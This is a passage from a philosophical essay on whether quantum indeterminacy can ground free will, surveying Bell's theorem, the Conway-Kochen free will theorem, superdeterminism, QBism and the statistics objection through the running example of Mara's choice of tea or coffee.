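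Salom accepts that chance alone doesn't produce freedom. He argues that a machine that consults a list of random numbers would have no better claim to consciousness than one without the list. He thinks the internal perspective makes the difference, and he regards it as a basic fact that no outside description implies. In the interpretations of quantum mechanics he favours, a measurement gets a single definite result only relative to some observer, so physics already needs such perspectives.

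But people also have an internal perspective on results they don't choose. When a physicist measures a spin and sees up, the result becomes definite for her and she experiences it, but she would not say she picked it. If Mara's choice of tea is a quantum outcome too, Salom has to explain how choosing tea differs from seeing spin up.

He supports the difference partly by appealing to experience. People perceive themselves as influencing what they do, and he thinks it artificial to call this an illusion once physics no longer requires us to. He adds the "other minds postulate", that the laws of physics must allow an agent's behaviour to make sense both as physics from outside and as conscious decision from inside. These are reasons to assume we are free unless something counts against it, but they don't identify what in Mara selects the tea.

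### Free will in bits

Georgiev (2023), in *Causal potency of consciousness in the physical world*, measures free will in bits, the same unit used for the information in Mara's record. He defines the amount of free will in a choice as the number of bits an outside observer should expect to gain from learning the choice, which is the observer's average surprise.

In Georgiev's example, Alice chooses between 0 and 1 a hundred times with no bias toward either. Each choice is worth one bit (½ × 1 + ½ × 1), so she exercises 100 bits of free will. Bob, who watches her, sees a random string. Georgiev writes that nothing about the string is random for Alice, because she made every choice and could have chosen otherwise. When Bob makes his own hundred choices, the string is random for Alice but not for him.

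Choices between two options contain less information when one option is more likely. A hundred choices contain about 97 bits if the probabilities are 60% and 40%, about 47 bits if they are 90% and 10%, and none if one option is certain. Mara's probabilities of 70% and 30% give about 88 bits for every hundred mornings.

The formula uses only probabilities, so a fair coin that someone tosses a hundred times also scores 100 bits. Georgiev replies that chess pieces move unpredictably only because the players move them, and that a coin likewise falls as the toss and the air make it fall. He argues that what matters for free will is whether the unpredictability arises inside Alice or somewhere else.

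This deals with the ordinary coin but not a quantum one. If a physicist measures an electron at right angles to its spin, each result has a probability of one half, and on the usual interpretation nothing outside the electron determines which one occurs. Georgiev accepts that quantum systems as simple as this have free will, and in his theory the free will of separate systems adds up. A million such electrons measured in one second would then together exercise more free will than Mara does in 3,000 years of breakfasts.

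The measure also falls as an agent's reasons get stronger. Suppose Mara learns that coffee is bad for her heart and now has tea 95% of the time. Her measured free will drops from 0.88 bits a morning to 0.29. Georgiev accepts this too, and holds that the more certain agents are of what they have learned, the less free will they have. List, who always orders a soft drink, would exercise none. The number may measure well how open a choice looks to an observer, but it is a strange measure of control, since Mara seems to have at least as much control when she acts on good information about her heart.

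Georgiev acknowledges that the equations do not include an agent who makes the choices, and that such an agent could be inside or outside the system. He puts it inside by identifying the mind with the quantum state of the brain. A scanner then shows a record of the outcomes that the mind has chosen. He concludes that Alice's mind cannot choose the state of Bob's brain, since each outcome belongs to the mind whose possibilities it realises.

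That settles whose outcome it is, but not whether it is a choice. In van Inwagen's replays, Mara's brain would start in the same quantum state every time, so on Georgiev's theory her mind would be the same too. Her mind would explain the 70%, but not why some replays ended in tea and others in coffee.

### Desires in cells and particles

The philosopher of physics Ruth Kastner (2026), in *Agent Choice via Quantum Flux in Living Systems*, begins with a bacterium that can move left or right. Nutrients from the right prime it to prefer that direction. Kastner proposes that the bacterium has a real choice, which it can make through any of a huge number of molecules in its cell fluid. A standard account would treat its movement as a mechanical response.

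In Kastner's model, a cell can make the same choice in many ways, much as a gas can stay at the same temperature while its molecules change their arrangement. A small version of the model has three molecules, three states in which a molecule can be ready to take part, and three directions in which the cell can measure the molecule's spin. Any combination of these can produce the same choice, which gives 27 ways to make it, and a real cell would have vastly more. She argues from this variety that the Born rule, which governs each measurement, need not govern the choice.

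No law determines the result of any of the measurements, and she thinks the cell can choose the result that takes it right. In a footnote, she argues that a will is at work here by appealing to Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason, that nothing happens without a reason why it happens that way and not another. She suggests that if no physical law supplies the reason for a particular result, an act of volition must.

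It is hard to keep the principle from applying to the act of volition as well. If the bacterium wills to go right because nutrients are coming from the right, it has a reason, but the nutrients then seem to settle its choice. If it could have willed to go left with the same nutrients and the same preference, the act has no sufficient reason. Leibniz avoided this problem by holding that a mind's reasons always settle its choice, but Kastner does not want that. She says her model leaves open how a cell senses the states of its molecules and how it carries out the measurements.

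More radically, Nayakar and Srikanth treat free will as an axiom and use it to explain why quantum events are undetermined. They accept that if agents can intervene in this way, quantum mechanics is not universal and a free agent's actions have no entirely physical explanation. Their proposal includes something that selects the outcome, but it leaves the regress of controlling variables that they themselves describe.

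The philosopher Philip Goff offers a simpler candidate. In an interview with Big Think, he describes "pan-agentialism", the view that the basic constituents of matter have rational agency as well as consciousness. Particles can't deliberate, he says, but they may be "responding rationally to incredibly basic desires". He proposes this to explain why natural selection produced consciousness, since complicated robots without inner experience could apparently have survived just as well as conscious animals.

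Goff doesn't apply the idea to quantum outcomes in the interview, but someone could. A desire is a better candidate than a bare act of will because it would explain why one result occurred and not the other. But a physicist can prepare a thousand electrons in exactly the same tilted state and find about 700 up and 300 down. If all the electrons have the same desire, it doesn't explain why they behave differently. If their desires differ, the desires are hidden variables, facts missing from the quantum description that fix the results, and the theorems about hidden variables apply to them.

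### Choosing the action and not the outcome

QBism, whose name began as an abbreviation of "Quantum Bayesianism", makes the agent central to quantum theory, but the agent does not choose the results. Fuchs and Stacey (2025), in *QBism, Polishing Some Points*, treat the theory as a handbook for people who have to bet on what will happen to them. In QBism, a quantum state is a summary of one person's expectations, not a property of an electron, so two people can assign different states to the same electron.

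On this view, the Born rule is advice about keeping one's expectations consistent. The average results someone expects from measuring a spin along three perpendicular directions determine what they should expect along a fourth. If that figure seems absurd, they should revise some of their expectations, but the rule does not specify which ones.

A measurement can be any action a person takes on the world, and its outcome is the experience that follows. Fuchs and Stacey's examples range from an optics experiment to a run across one of the busiest roundabouts in Paris. So a physicist chooses the direction in which to measure an electron's spin, but she does not choose the outcome. *The Limit and Its Ground*, a 2026 paper on QBism and realism, similarly treats the Born rule as a constraint that is the same for every agent, and does not leave it to the agent to decide what may happen.

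When Ben is the one betting, he bets on Mara. He asks what she is drinking, and her answer is the outcome of his action. If he gives tea a probability of 70%, that is a fact about Ben. Even if he is certain, she may answer differently, just as someone can trust a partner completely and still be betrayed. This explains why Mara looks random from outside, since the probabilities are the outsider's.

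QBism doesn't explain what settles an agent's choice. Fuchs and Stacey write that "nature does what it wants, without a mechanism underneath", and they also reject objective chances because these would make events less independent. They hope eventually to describe measurement as one case of a creative process that goes on everywhere, with or without people, a hope they connect with William James. Like James, they allow for events that nothing guaranteed beforehand. But they don't claim that an agent's reasons determine those events from within, so QBism gives less support than its talk of agents might suggest to the idea that a choice can look random from outside and be determined from inside.

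### Quantum events in the brain

These proposals apply to Mara only if quantum events are part of the process by which her brain decides. Quantum events can also affect decisions from outside that process. A light-sensitive cell in the eye can respond to a single particle of light, so if someone has agreed to press a button when they see a very faint flash, one quantum event may determine whether they press it. In that case the person is reacting to the event, as Compton's physicist does when he goes to lunch.

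Salom suggests that the brain amplifies quantum randomness, but says it is unclear whether this randomness plays a significant part in how the brain works. Georgiev points to ion channels, the protein gates that let electric charge in and out of nerve cells. Whether a gate is open depends on the positions of its atoms, for which quantum theory gives only probabilities. A chance opening might trigger a cell that was already close to firing. But heat also opens channels irregularly by jostling molecules, so we can't tell from a cell's irregularity how much of it is quantum in origin. Georgiev leaves precise quantum models of nerve cells for later work.

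*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) surveys the more ambitious suggestions. One places the quantum part of the mind in the spins of atomic nuclei in the brain. Another, by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, places it in microtubules, the fine protein tubes that help give cells their shape. Supporters argue that such ideas are feasible because quantum effects may help plants to capture light, birds to navigate by the earth's magnetic field and enzymes to speed up reactions. These examples weaken the objection that living things are too warm and wet for quantum effects, but none of them involves a brain making a decision.

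Researchers also dispute how long such effects could last. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the kind of state Penrose and Hameroff's proposal requires would break down in about a ten-trillionth of a second, while a nerve cell takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Supporters of the microtubule proposal replied with estimates of up to about a ten-thousandth of a second. D'Ariano and Faggin, Salom, Georgiev and Kastner all argue from theory, and none reports an experiment in which a quantum event inside a brain changed a decision.

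Adlam and colleagues make a different objection, which would hold even if delicate quantum states lasted all morning. They define an agent as something that can model its surroundings, use the model to compare the likely results of different actions, and reliably carry out the best one. To compare tea with coffee, Mara needs two copies of her model of the morning, one for imagining drinking tea and one for imagining drinking coffee. But the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics shows that no process can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state.

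Imperfect copying doesn't help much. On a scale where a perfect copy scores 1 and a random guess averages 1/2, the best general method turns one original into two copies that score 5/6 each. Keeping the original and guessing the other would average 3/4. With more options to compare, each copy's score falls towards 2/3. Even unlimited perfect copies would not be enough. Adlam and colleagues prove that a purely quantum process cannot reliably compare the results and carry out the best action.

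Copying is easy when the possible states are clearly distinct and the agent knows them in advance, as with everyday objects. Adlam and colleagues conclude that deliberation needs this ordinary, non-quantum information. Their argument doesn't rule out a brain that combines quantum and ordinary information. D'Ariano and Faggin already give their conscious agents an ordinary memory, and suggest that the brain prepares the same experience many times so that it can record the experience. Adlam and colleagues ask where these repetitions come from, since the theorem forbids producing them from one unknown state.

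A combined brain could work out the consequences of tea and of coffee in the ordinary way and leave only the last step to a quantum event. That would avoid the copying problem, but Mara would finish deliberating before the event happened, and the event would do the same job as the wheel of fortune in her head. Kane instead wants chance to be present throughout the effort of deciding. Adlam and colleagues doubt that anyone has described how this could work physically. If Mara is already in a quantum state that combines intending to have tea with intending to have coffee, they see no clear way for her to stop and consider a third option, such as orange juice.

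## Theorems about hidden causes of quantum outcomes

Mara's sleep rule is a hidden cause that determines which drink she chooses. An observer who cannot see the rule can only assign her choice a probability of 70%. A quantum result might have a hidden cause too, perhaps a basic desire like those Goff suspects particles have. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that hidden causes of one broad kind would change the results of certain experiments.

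### Bell's limit

Suppose a source sends out pairs of particles, one to a physicist on Earth and the other to a physicist on Mars, which is minutes away even at the speed of light. Each physicist measures the spin of every arriving particle along one of two directions, picks the direction at the last moment, and writes down +1 or −1. Perhaps each particle leaves the source with a definite result in store for every direction. For a single pair, let A and A′ be the results in store for the two directions on Earth, and B and B′ those for the two directions on Mars. Then consider this sum:

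A×B + A×B′ + A′×B − A′×B′

The sum equals A×(B + B′) + A′×(B − B′). If B and B′ are the same, the second term is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first term is zero and the second is 2 or −2. The sum is therefore 2 or −2 for every pair, and its average over many pairs cannot exceed 2.

No one can check all four products on one pair, because each physicist measures only one direction on each pair. But if the choice of directions is unrelated to the predetermined results, each combination of directions gets a fair sample of the pairs. The physicists can then average each product separately and combine the four averages.

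Quantum theory predicts a larger total for entangled particles, which it describes as a single system however far apart they are. For one kind of entangled pair, the average product is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, once the physicist on Mars reverses the sign of every result. The physicists can choose directions that are 45° apart in three of the four combinations, which gives an average of 0.707 each, and 135° apart in the fourth, which gives −0.707. The sum subtracts the fourth average, so the total is 4 × 0.707, or about 2.83. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* (2004), experiments since the 1970s have agreed with quantum theory, with few exceptions, and in 2015 experimenters closed the two main loopholes in earlier tests.

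Bell showed in 1971 that the average would still be at most 2 if each particle carried only probabilities and chance settled its result on the spot. The results on Earth and Mars match too well to be explained by each particle following its own rule or settling its result by its own independent chance.

Bell's proof relies on two main assumptions. One is that nothing on Mars, including the choice of direction there, influences the result on Earth faster than light could. The other is that the physicists' settings are independent of the particles' hidden properties. (The proof also takes it for granted that each measurement has a single result, which the many-worlds version of quantum theory denies.)

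Bell did not think the assumption about settings required free will, though people often describe it that way. *The super-indeterminism in orthodox quantum mechanics* (Walleczek, 2016) quotes his remark that settings need only be "effectively free for the purposes at hand". Bell expected chaotic processes or a computer's pseudorandom numbers to be good enough. Mara's cipher would also be good enough, even though its seed fixes every output, provided the particles' properties are independent of the seed.

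In *Challenging local realism with human choices*, Abellán, Acín and colleagues (2018) let people choose the settings. About 100,000 volunteers played an online game in which they typed zeros and ones as unpredictably as they could, and their 97,347,490 digits set the apparatus in 13 experiments. About 52% of the digits were zeros, and players switched from one digit to the other 64% of the time, where a fair coin would do so half the time. These patterns did not invalidate the tests, because Bell's argument allows patterned settings as long as they are independent of the particles. The results contradicted local hidden causes. Abellán and colleagues conclude that if human will is free, some physical events are impossible to predict. A determinist can accept this conditional and reply that the players' digits and the particles might share common causes.

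### Thirty-three directions

The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen reached a related conclusion without using averages or probabilities. Conway and Kochen (2006), in *The Free Will Theorem*, consider a type of particle with "spin 1", for which measuring the square of the spin along any direction gives 0 or 1. They rely on three axioms:

- SPIN: measurements along three mutually perpendicular directions always give two 1s and one 0.
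- TWIN: physicists can prepare pairs of particles that give the same result whenever both physicists measure the same direction, however far apart they are.
- FIN: there is a maximum speed at which information can travel.

Critics asked what counts as information, so Conway and Kochen, in *Reply to Comments of Bassi, Ghirardi, and Tumulka*, replaced FIN with an axiom called MIN. In *The Strong Free Will Theorem* (Conway and Kochen, 2008), MIN states that each physicist can freely choose among a small set of directions, and that neither particle's result depends on the other physicist's choice. The second condition comes from relativity. If two events are so far apart that light could not get from one to the other, some observers will find that the first happened earlier and others that the second did, so an influence between them would run backwards in time for some observers.

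SPIN alone conflicts with the idea that results exist in advance. If a particle had a preset result for every direction, each set of three perpendicular directions would contain exactly one 0, so two perpendicular directions could never both have 0. Kochen and Ernst Specker proved in the 1960s that no set of preset results can meet these conditions. Their proof used 117 directions, but Conway and Kochen use a set of 33 that the physicist Asher Peres found.

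One of the three axes x, y and z must have 0, so the proof supposes it is x. Every direction perpendicular to x then has 1, including the diagonal halfway between y and z. This diagonal and two other directions are all perpendicular to each other, so one of those two must have 0. By symmetry, it doesn't matter which. That 0 forces a 1 on each direction perpendicular to it, and so on, until the two diagonals between x and z both have 0, which is impossible because they are perpendicular to each other.

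TWIN and MIN together rule out the one remaining defense of hidden causes, that the result for a direction might depend on which other two directions the physicist measures with it. The physicist on Mars measures only one direction, and the result has to match the one on Earth for that direction, whichever other two directions the physicist on Earth measures with it. If the past fixed the results, the particle on Mars would need a single result for each of the 33 directions, which is impossible. *Quantum Mechanics* (2010), a text on the theory's foundations, counts about 10²⁹ ways of giving results to all the measurements the two physicists might make, and every one of them violates SPIN or TWIN.

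Conway and Kochen conclude that if the physicists' choices are not functions of the past, the particles' results are not functions of the past either. They also checked that the argument holds with imperfect equipment. If the past fixed the results, violations of the axioms would have to occur at least once in every 40 experiments. Pointing errors of up to a degree would cause violations in fewer than one in 800.

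### Dice thrown in advance

Conway and Kochen denied that chance could explain the particles' results. If a result depended on dice thrown at the moment of measurement, they argued, the dice could just as well have been thrown long before and a list of the throws made available to the particle. The list would then be part of the past, and the theorem shows that the past does not fix the result. They preferred to call the particles free, because "free behavior can be twinned, while random behavior cannot".

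If this were right, physics would contain something that is neither determined nor random, which is what defenders of Mara's third account need. But *Comment on "The Free Will Theorem"* (Tumulka 2006) pointed to an existing theory of pure chance that agrees with relativity and with the predictions of quantum theory for such pairs. In that theory, the probabilities of the two results taken together depend on the settings at both ends, so nobody could draw up the list of throws without knowing both settings in advance. Conway and Kochen replied that there could be a separate list for each of the 1,320 combinations of settings (40 on Earth × 33 on Mars), and the particles would follow the list for whichever combination the physicists chose.

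Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues (2009), in *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?*, found the mistake in this reply. The particle on Earth could follow the appropriate list only if its response depended on the choice made on Mars, which MIN forbids, so generating the random values in advance does make a difference.

Goldstein and colleagues also give an example in which the results are random and all three axioms hold. On Earth, the three results that SPIN allows are equally likely. If the direction measured on Mars is one of the three measured on Earth, the result matches the one for that direction on Earth. Otherwise, it is 0 with probability one third and 1 with probability two thirds. Neither physicist's choice changes the probabilities at the other end. For example, the probability of getting 0 on Mars is one third whichever directions are chosen on Earth.

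Kochen suggested to Tumulka that MIN should apply to the actual result and not only to its probability. Goldstein and colleagues could not see what this would mean in a theory where results are random, and they seem to be right. It would require a fact about how the same random event would have turned out if the physicist on Mars had chosen differently, and there is no such fact about a random event.

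For deterministic theories the theorem holds, but Goldstein and colleagues point out that its conclusion already followed from Bell's work. *Constraints on determinism* (2014) restates the theorem as a contradiction between determinism, freely chosen settings, the independence of each result from the distant setting, and the outcome of the experiment. The argument's main advantage over Bell's is that it needs no assumptions about probability.

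### What "free" means in the theorem

Conway and Kochen chose the words "free will" to be provocative, and defined a choice or a result as free if it is not a function of the past. A biased coin in Mara's brain would be free in this sense. Latorre (2013), in *Quantum Will*, objects that a will involves weighing options and foreseeing their consequences, so "quantum randomness follows no will".

Conway and Kochen's proof that their axioms are consistent supports Latorre's point. They imagine an agent, Janus, who decides the particles' results one at a time. If the axioms force a result, Janus fills it in. Otherwise, he can use "a truly random coin, or his own free will". The proof works with either, so the axioms give no way to tell whether an unforced result came from free will or a coin.

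Walleczek calls the theorem circular, because it assumes undetermined choices and derives undetermined results. That is a little harsh, since it takes some work to get from people's choices to particles' results. But the conclusion does depend on the assumption, and Kochen (2022), in *On the Free Will Theorem*, tried to do without it. If the past fixed the results, he reasons, a computer could display the coming result for each of the 40 perpendicular sets in turn. At least one displayed result would violate SPIN. The physicist stops at the first one that does and measures that set, and the actual result, which obeys SPIN, contradicts the displayed one. A machine could follow this procedure, so it takes no free will. But the computer has to show what would happen in all 40 measurements while the hidden facts stay the same. A determinist can reply that the past fixes only the result of the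 measurement that takes place, and that the hidden facts might have been different if the physicist had been going to measure something else.

The theorems are also about entangled particles, not decisions. Conway and Kochen "strongly believe" that the brain combines the freedom of its particles into our own, and Kochen speculates that it could do so if it works as a network of quantum bits. They give no mechanism and no evidence from brains. The sleep rule remains possible for Mara. She has no twin on Mars whose drinks match hers too well for private rules to explain, so no theorem rules out a hidden fact in her body that fixes what she drinks.

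### Hidden causes that remain possible

Quantum results can have a hidden cause if one of Bell's assumptions is false. In the theory of de Broglie and Bohm, every particle always has an exact position, and a wave guides its motion. When a physicist measures an electron's spin, the electron goes up or down depending on where in the wave it started. The result looks random because nobody can know the starting position well enough to predict the result. A single wave guides both particles of an entangled pair, so turning the apparatus that measures one particle instantly affects the motion of the other, however far apart they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bell repeatedly cited this theory as proof that hidden variables are possible.

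Conway and Kochen hold that nobody can make Bohm's theory fit relativity, because its instant effects require a single true order of events on Earth and Mars. Its defenders usually accept such an order and add that no experiment can reveal it. The theory is a clear case of a result that looks random to every observer but is fixed by a physical state. But that state follows from earlier states, all the way back, so the particle is no more self-determined than a billiard ball.

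Conway and Kochen also show how to remove the determinism from Bohm's theory without changing any prediction. In the theory, the particles' starting positions lie somewhere within a range of possibilities, and each experiment narrows the range because observers learn more. One can suppose instead that only the range exists, and that it narrows because the particles have made free choices.

Superdeterminism gives up the other assumption. It holds that the settings and the hidden properties of the particles are correlated even when physicists use the best random procedure available. Waegell (2026), in *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality*, compares this to dealing a deck of cards face down into two piles. If someone then found all the red cards in one pile and all the black in the other, they would stop trusting the way they had divided the deck. In a superdeterministic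 theory, nobody can see the properties involved in the correlation, so nobody has a reason to distrust the procedure.

Waegell also imagines a goblin who picks the hidden properties of each pair and then makes the physicists choose settings that suit those properties. The goblin could reproduce the 2.83 without any faster-than-light influence, and the settings would still look random.

Waegell considers what superdeterminism would mean for people who make choices. Suppose Mara sets the apparatus according to her drink, vertical for tea and horizontal for coffee. Judging by her record, she could have either on any morning. But in a superdeterministic theory, a particle's hidden properties might make coffee impossible on a particular morning, giving it a probability of 0 rather than 30%, even though she believes she could have it. Ordinary determinism also leaves her only one possible drink,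 but it doesn't tie that drink to the particle she is about to measure. By Waegell's standard, two things can count as independent in a deterministic world even if they share causes in the distant past.

Superdeterminism therefore keeps hidden causes by denying that the experimenter's choice is free. It also threatens experiments in general. A drug trial, for example, is informative only if the coin toss that assigns patients to the drug has nothing to do with how ill they are. Conway and Kochen object that we might then confirm false laws because nature prevents the tests that would refute them. Supporters can answer that the correlations might matter only in quantum experiments, but they would need a theory that explains why.

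Finally, whatever settles a result might come into existence only with the result, rather than in the past or somewhere distant. Whitehead's events are like this, and so is Mara's choice on her third account. The theorems allow this, but they make it stranger. When the physicists measure the same direction, the twin particles always agree. If each particle had its own will, the two wills would have to agree every time, though neither could depend on what the other physicist was measuring. Conway and Kochen therefore call the particles only "semi-free" and treat the pair as making one decision, whereas a person's choices have no such partner. And as the example by Goldstein and colleagues shows, a chance event that belongs to the pair as a whole would explain the agreement just as well.

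### A choice inside a sealed laboratory

All of this assumes that once someone has made a choice, it is a fact for everyone. A thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner raises doubts about whether the same is true of measurement results. In it, a friend of Wigner's measures a particle in a perfectly sealed laboratory and sees one of two possible results. Wigner, who is outside, applies quantum theory to the whole laboratory, including his friend, and describes it as a combination of both results.

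*Questioning the absoluteness of free choices when internalized in Wigner's friend scenarios* (Walleghem, 2026) replaces the measurement with a free choice. Two friends in separate sealed laboratories each choose 0 or 1, and each sends out a particle that records the choice. Two distant colleagues can either read these records or make a different measurement, which gives "plus" or "minus" and destroys the record. Wigner can either ask the friends what they chose or make a joint quantum measurement on both laboratories, which has four possible results.

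Wigner's measurement has four possible results. Quantum theory excludes the first if both friends chose 0, the second if the first friend chose 0 and the second friend's particle gave "plus", the third if the first friend's particle gave "plus" and the second friend chose 0, and the fourth if both particles gave "plus". In about one run in 16, both friends choose 0 and both particles give "plus". If the friends' choices are facts for everyone, and if what the distant colleagues and Wigner decide to measure cannot affect those choices, then all four results are impossible in such a run, even though Wigner must get one of them.

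At least one of the assumptions must be false, and different versions of quantum theory reject different ones. In theories where quantum states collapse on their own, Wigner could not treat a laboratory with a person in it this way. Bohm's theory would presumably treat the choices as facts for everyone and allow faster-than-light influences. Many-worlds and QBism might deny that a choice has one value for everyone.

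Nobody can carry out the experiment, since it would require complete quantum control over a laboratory with a person inside. It also assumes that whatever produces the friends' choices is physical and inside the laboratories, so it would not apply to a will outside physics. Walleghem does not present it as an argument against free choice. It does suggest an unusual version of the claim about inside and outside, in which a choice is definite for the person who made it but not yet for someone outside. However, the choice would become just as definite for anyone who asked her about it. The objection to Salom's internal perspective also applies here, since a result can be definite for someone who did not pick it.

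## Whether an inner choice can obey statistical laws

A will that settles each quantum outcome as it happens must still produce each one about as often as physics predicts. If Mara's drink depended on a tilted electron every morning, she would be free to have tea or coffee on any given day, but over 1,000 days she would have tea about 700 times. Critics say that her will would have to break the probabilities or match them by a miracle. The philosopher Thomas Müller, who has tried to answer these critics, calls this the statistics objection.

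The worry is older than quantum mechanics. *Degrees of freedom* (Thyssen and Wenmackers, 2020) traces it to the nineteenth century, when the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet noticed how similar crime figures were from year to year. The English historian Henry Thomas Buckle took such regularities as evidence against free will. They are weak evidence, because crime figures are only totals of what people have done. If everyone in Belgium stopped stealing, the figure for theft would fall to zero without breaking any law of nature.

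Most physicists treat the Born rule as a law of nature, and it fixes the proportions of outcomes in advance. Müller uses chess to explain how such a law differs from the rules of a game, which determine which opening moves are legal but not how often players make them. If the rules also required that 44% of games begin with the king's pawn, players could break them by agreeing to open differently for a year, even though each game on its own would be legal.

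### A will that changes the odds

In "Do Electrons Think?", a 1949 BBC talk transcribed by kloimhardt (2025), Schrödinger considered a particle that takes one path in two thirds of cases and another in one third. Physicists loosely call this a choice. He argued that if a mind could use the choice freely, the proportions would no longer hold over many cases. He thought this would be as bad as breaking a law that determined each case.

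He repeated the argument in *Science and Humanism* (1951), against the physicist Pascual Jordan, who had suggested that free will fills the gap left by quantum physics. Schrödinger also argued that people don't behave statistically, since the same person in precisely the same moral situation always does the same thing. He gave no evidence for this, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because nobody is ever in precisely the same situation twice.

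Schrödinger also reported an objection by the philosopher Ernst Cassirer, who argued that motives ranging from greed and spite to love and religious devotion determine how people behave towards each other, so pure chance is the last thing that could correspond to ethical conduct in the physical world. Schrödinger concluded that physical determinism might suit the will quite well, since the will is "not always easy to predict 'from outside', but usually extremely determined 'from inside'". This is one of the clearest statements of the contrast between outside and inside, and Schrödinger, an opponent of quantum free will, used it to support compatibilism.

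The statistics objection is strongest when someone changes her habits. Suppose Mara gives up coffee and has tea on the next 60 mornings. If each drink still corresponded to an electron with a 70% chance of "up" (tea), the chance of this would be about one in two billion. People give up coffee all the time, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Perhaps no such electron corresponds to her drink, perhaps her resolution changes the electron's state and therefore the odds, or perhaps the Born rule fails when she decides.

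Nayakar and Srikanth accept that free choices can violate the Born rule. In their theory, a free choice can't produce an outcome whose probability is zero, but it can change the proportions in which the possible outcomes occur. They say it would generally violate the conservation of energy too. These violations make their theory testable in principle. Laboratory experiments have confirmed the Born rule with great precision, but nobody has checked it inside a brain that is making a decision.

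### A will that matches the odds

Suppose that many free actions have a physical component to which physics gives a 32% chance. To match those odds, people would have to choose these actions close to 32% of the time over a large number of occasions. But defenders of agent causation hold that the person, not the odds, settles each choice. Derk Pereboom, a philosopher who doubts that people have the kind of free will that moral responsibility requires, used this example in 2001 to argue that the match would be a coincidence too wild to believe.

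A single match would not be very surprising. If a will with no ties to physics were equally likely to choose tea any number of times from 0 to 1,000, its total would land between 660 and 740 about 8% of the time. But everybody's choices would have to match the odds physics gives, and for ten people the chance of that is about one in 80 billion. These figures assume that every total is equally likely, but nobody has a good reason to assume that, or anything else, about how an unconstrained will would behave. A defender of agent causation can therefore deny that the coincidence has any particular probability, though the match would still have no explanation.

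People sometimes follow a rule of their own free will. kloimhardt, who disagrees with Schrödinger, gives the example of drivers, who on average obey the speed limit. But drivers know the limit and can check the speedometer, whereas Mara doesn't know she is supposed to have tea 70% of the time. If she knew and tried to comply, an observer could tell. For example, she could keep a tally to make sure she had tea on exactly seven of every ten mornings, but independent choices with a 70% chance of tea give exactly seven in only about 27% of ten-morning blocks.

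Randolph Clarke's theory, in which Mara and her reasons both cause the choice, avoids the coincidence because laws of nature govern her contribution along with theirs. The 70% then describes their joint tendency to cause the choice of tea, so no independent power has to match the laws of physics. But the record would be the same if her reasons alone caused tea 70% of the time, without any contribution from her as a person. The statistics objection therefore doesn't threaten Clarke's theory, since no statistics could count for or against it.

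Another reply is that there are no fixed odds to match. Mara's chance of having tea may change from one morning to the next, partly because of what she did the day before, and some brain research suggests that the chances of particular behaviours do drift this way. This makes the objection harder to test but doesn't remove it. Weather conditions never repeat exactly, but we can collect all the days with a forecast 70% chance of rain and check whether it rained on about 70% of them. Someone with a complete physical description of Mara every morning could do the same for her tea. No one has such a description, so Pereboom's premise that human choices match the odds relies on experiments with much simpler things.

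### A million copies of one decision

Philip Goff, who suggested that particles respond to basic desires, removes the drift with a thought experiment in which every case is identical. He was answering the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, one of Potter's co-authors. Mitchell had argued that physics leaves several futures open and that the organism settles which one happens. He called this room for the organism to choose "causal slack".

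Goff, in *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?* (2020), imagines deciding whether to water his dragon tree. Suppose the Born rule gives a 90% chance that his particles end up arranged as they would be if he watered it. If someone made a million exact duplicates of him, about 900,000 would water the plant, and the same would be true of a second million. The total for each million would nearly always be between 899,000 and 901,000. Goff argues that if the decision were completely up to each duplicate, there would be no such predictable figure. He concludes that probabilities constrain people as much as deterministic laws do.

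Predictable totals don't by themselves show that people lack freedom. If a million people walk across a high bridge, nearly all will choose not to jump off, because they share an excellent reason not to. Goff's duplicates also share their reasons, which could explain why most of them water the plant. But those reasons can't explain why the other 100,000 don't, or why the split matches a number that someone could have calculated from the particles. The duplicates are van Inwagen's replays run all at once, with the important difference that we can now calculate the proportion in advance from physics.

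Goff's own solution is to reinterpret the laws. Following the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, he holds that laws of physics describe what happens when no other cause interferes. Physicists can predict where a dropped apple will be after half a second, and someone who catches it before then has not refuted the prediction. In the same way, the Born rule might give the odds for Goff's particles if there is no higher-level power of choice. If there is such a power, 600,000 duplicates might water the plant without contradicting physics.

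This answers the objection, but it gives up the idea that a choice looks like quantum randomness from outside. An observer who knew the Born probabilities would find that people depart from them. Goff accepts that whether such powers exist is an empirical question about the brain. Another of his papers, *Panpsychism and Free Will*, argues that agent causation at the level of the smallest things is coherent and consistent with observation.

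In *Does quantum mechanics rescue free will?* (2020), the science writer Philip Ball says he thinks the duplicates prove nothing, because the question they raise has no meaning in quantum physics. He points out that nobody can specify which arrangements of particles count as watering Susan. For example, it is unclear whether a little water counts, or watering her after lunch instead of before. Ball thinks no amount of computing power would help, because quantum states don't describe decisions. He adds that nobody has ever written down the quantum state of a live cat.

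A reader replied under Ball's post that a moisture detector in the pot would be enough. If the detector goes off, Goff has almost certainly watered the plant, and the few exceptions don't affect the total much. This seems right if quantum theory applies to everything, because the theory then gives some probability that the detector will go off, even if no one can calculate it. Ball could answer that we don't know whether the theory applies to whole people, but then quantum randomness offers no support for free choice either.

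### When the reason arrives

The idea that something inside Mara settles what physics leaves to chance also has a timing problem. Suppose physics gives tea a chance of 0.7 one morning, whatever else was true beforehand, and Mara's reason for her choice settles what she drinks. Then she either had the reason before she chose or came to have it only in choosing.

In the first case, she has coffee whenever she has an early meeting and tea whenever she doesn't, and she has early meetings on 30% of mornings. She therefore has tea on 70% of mornings, exactly as physics predicts. But the chance of tea is 0 on mornings with a meeting and 1 on the others, and 0.7 is only the best estimate for someone who hasn't seen her calendar. Her meetings are a hidden variable, and if the event behind her choice is a quantum one, the theorems about hidden causes apply to them.

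A reason that only makes tea more or less likely has the same problem. If the chance of tea is 0.7 whatever else was true, it is 0.7 with or without the meeting, so the meeting makes no difference.

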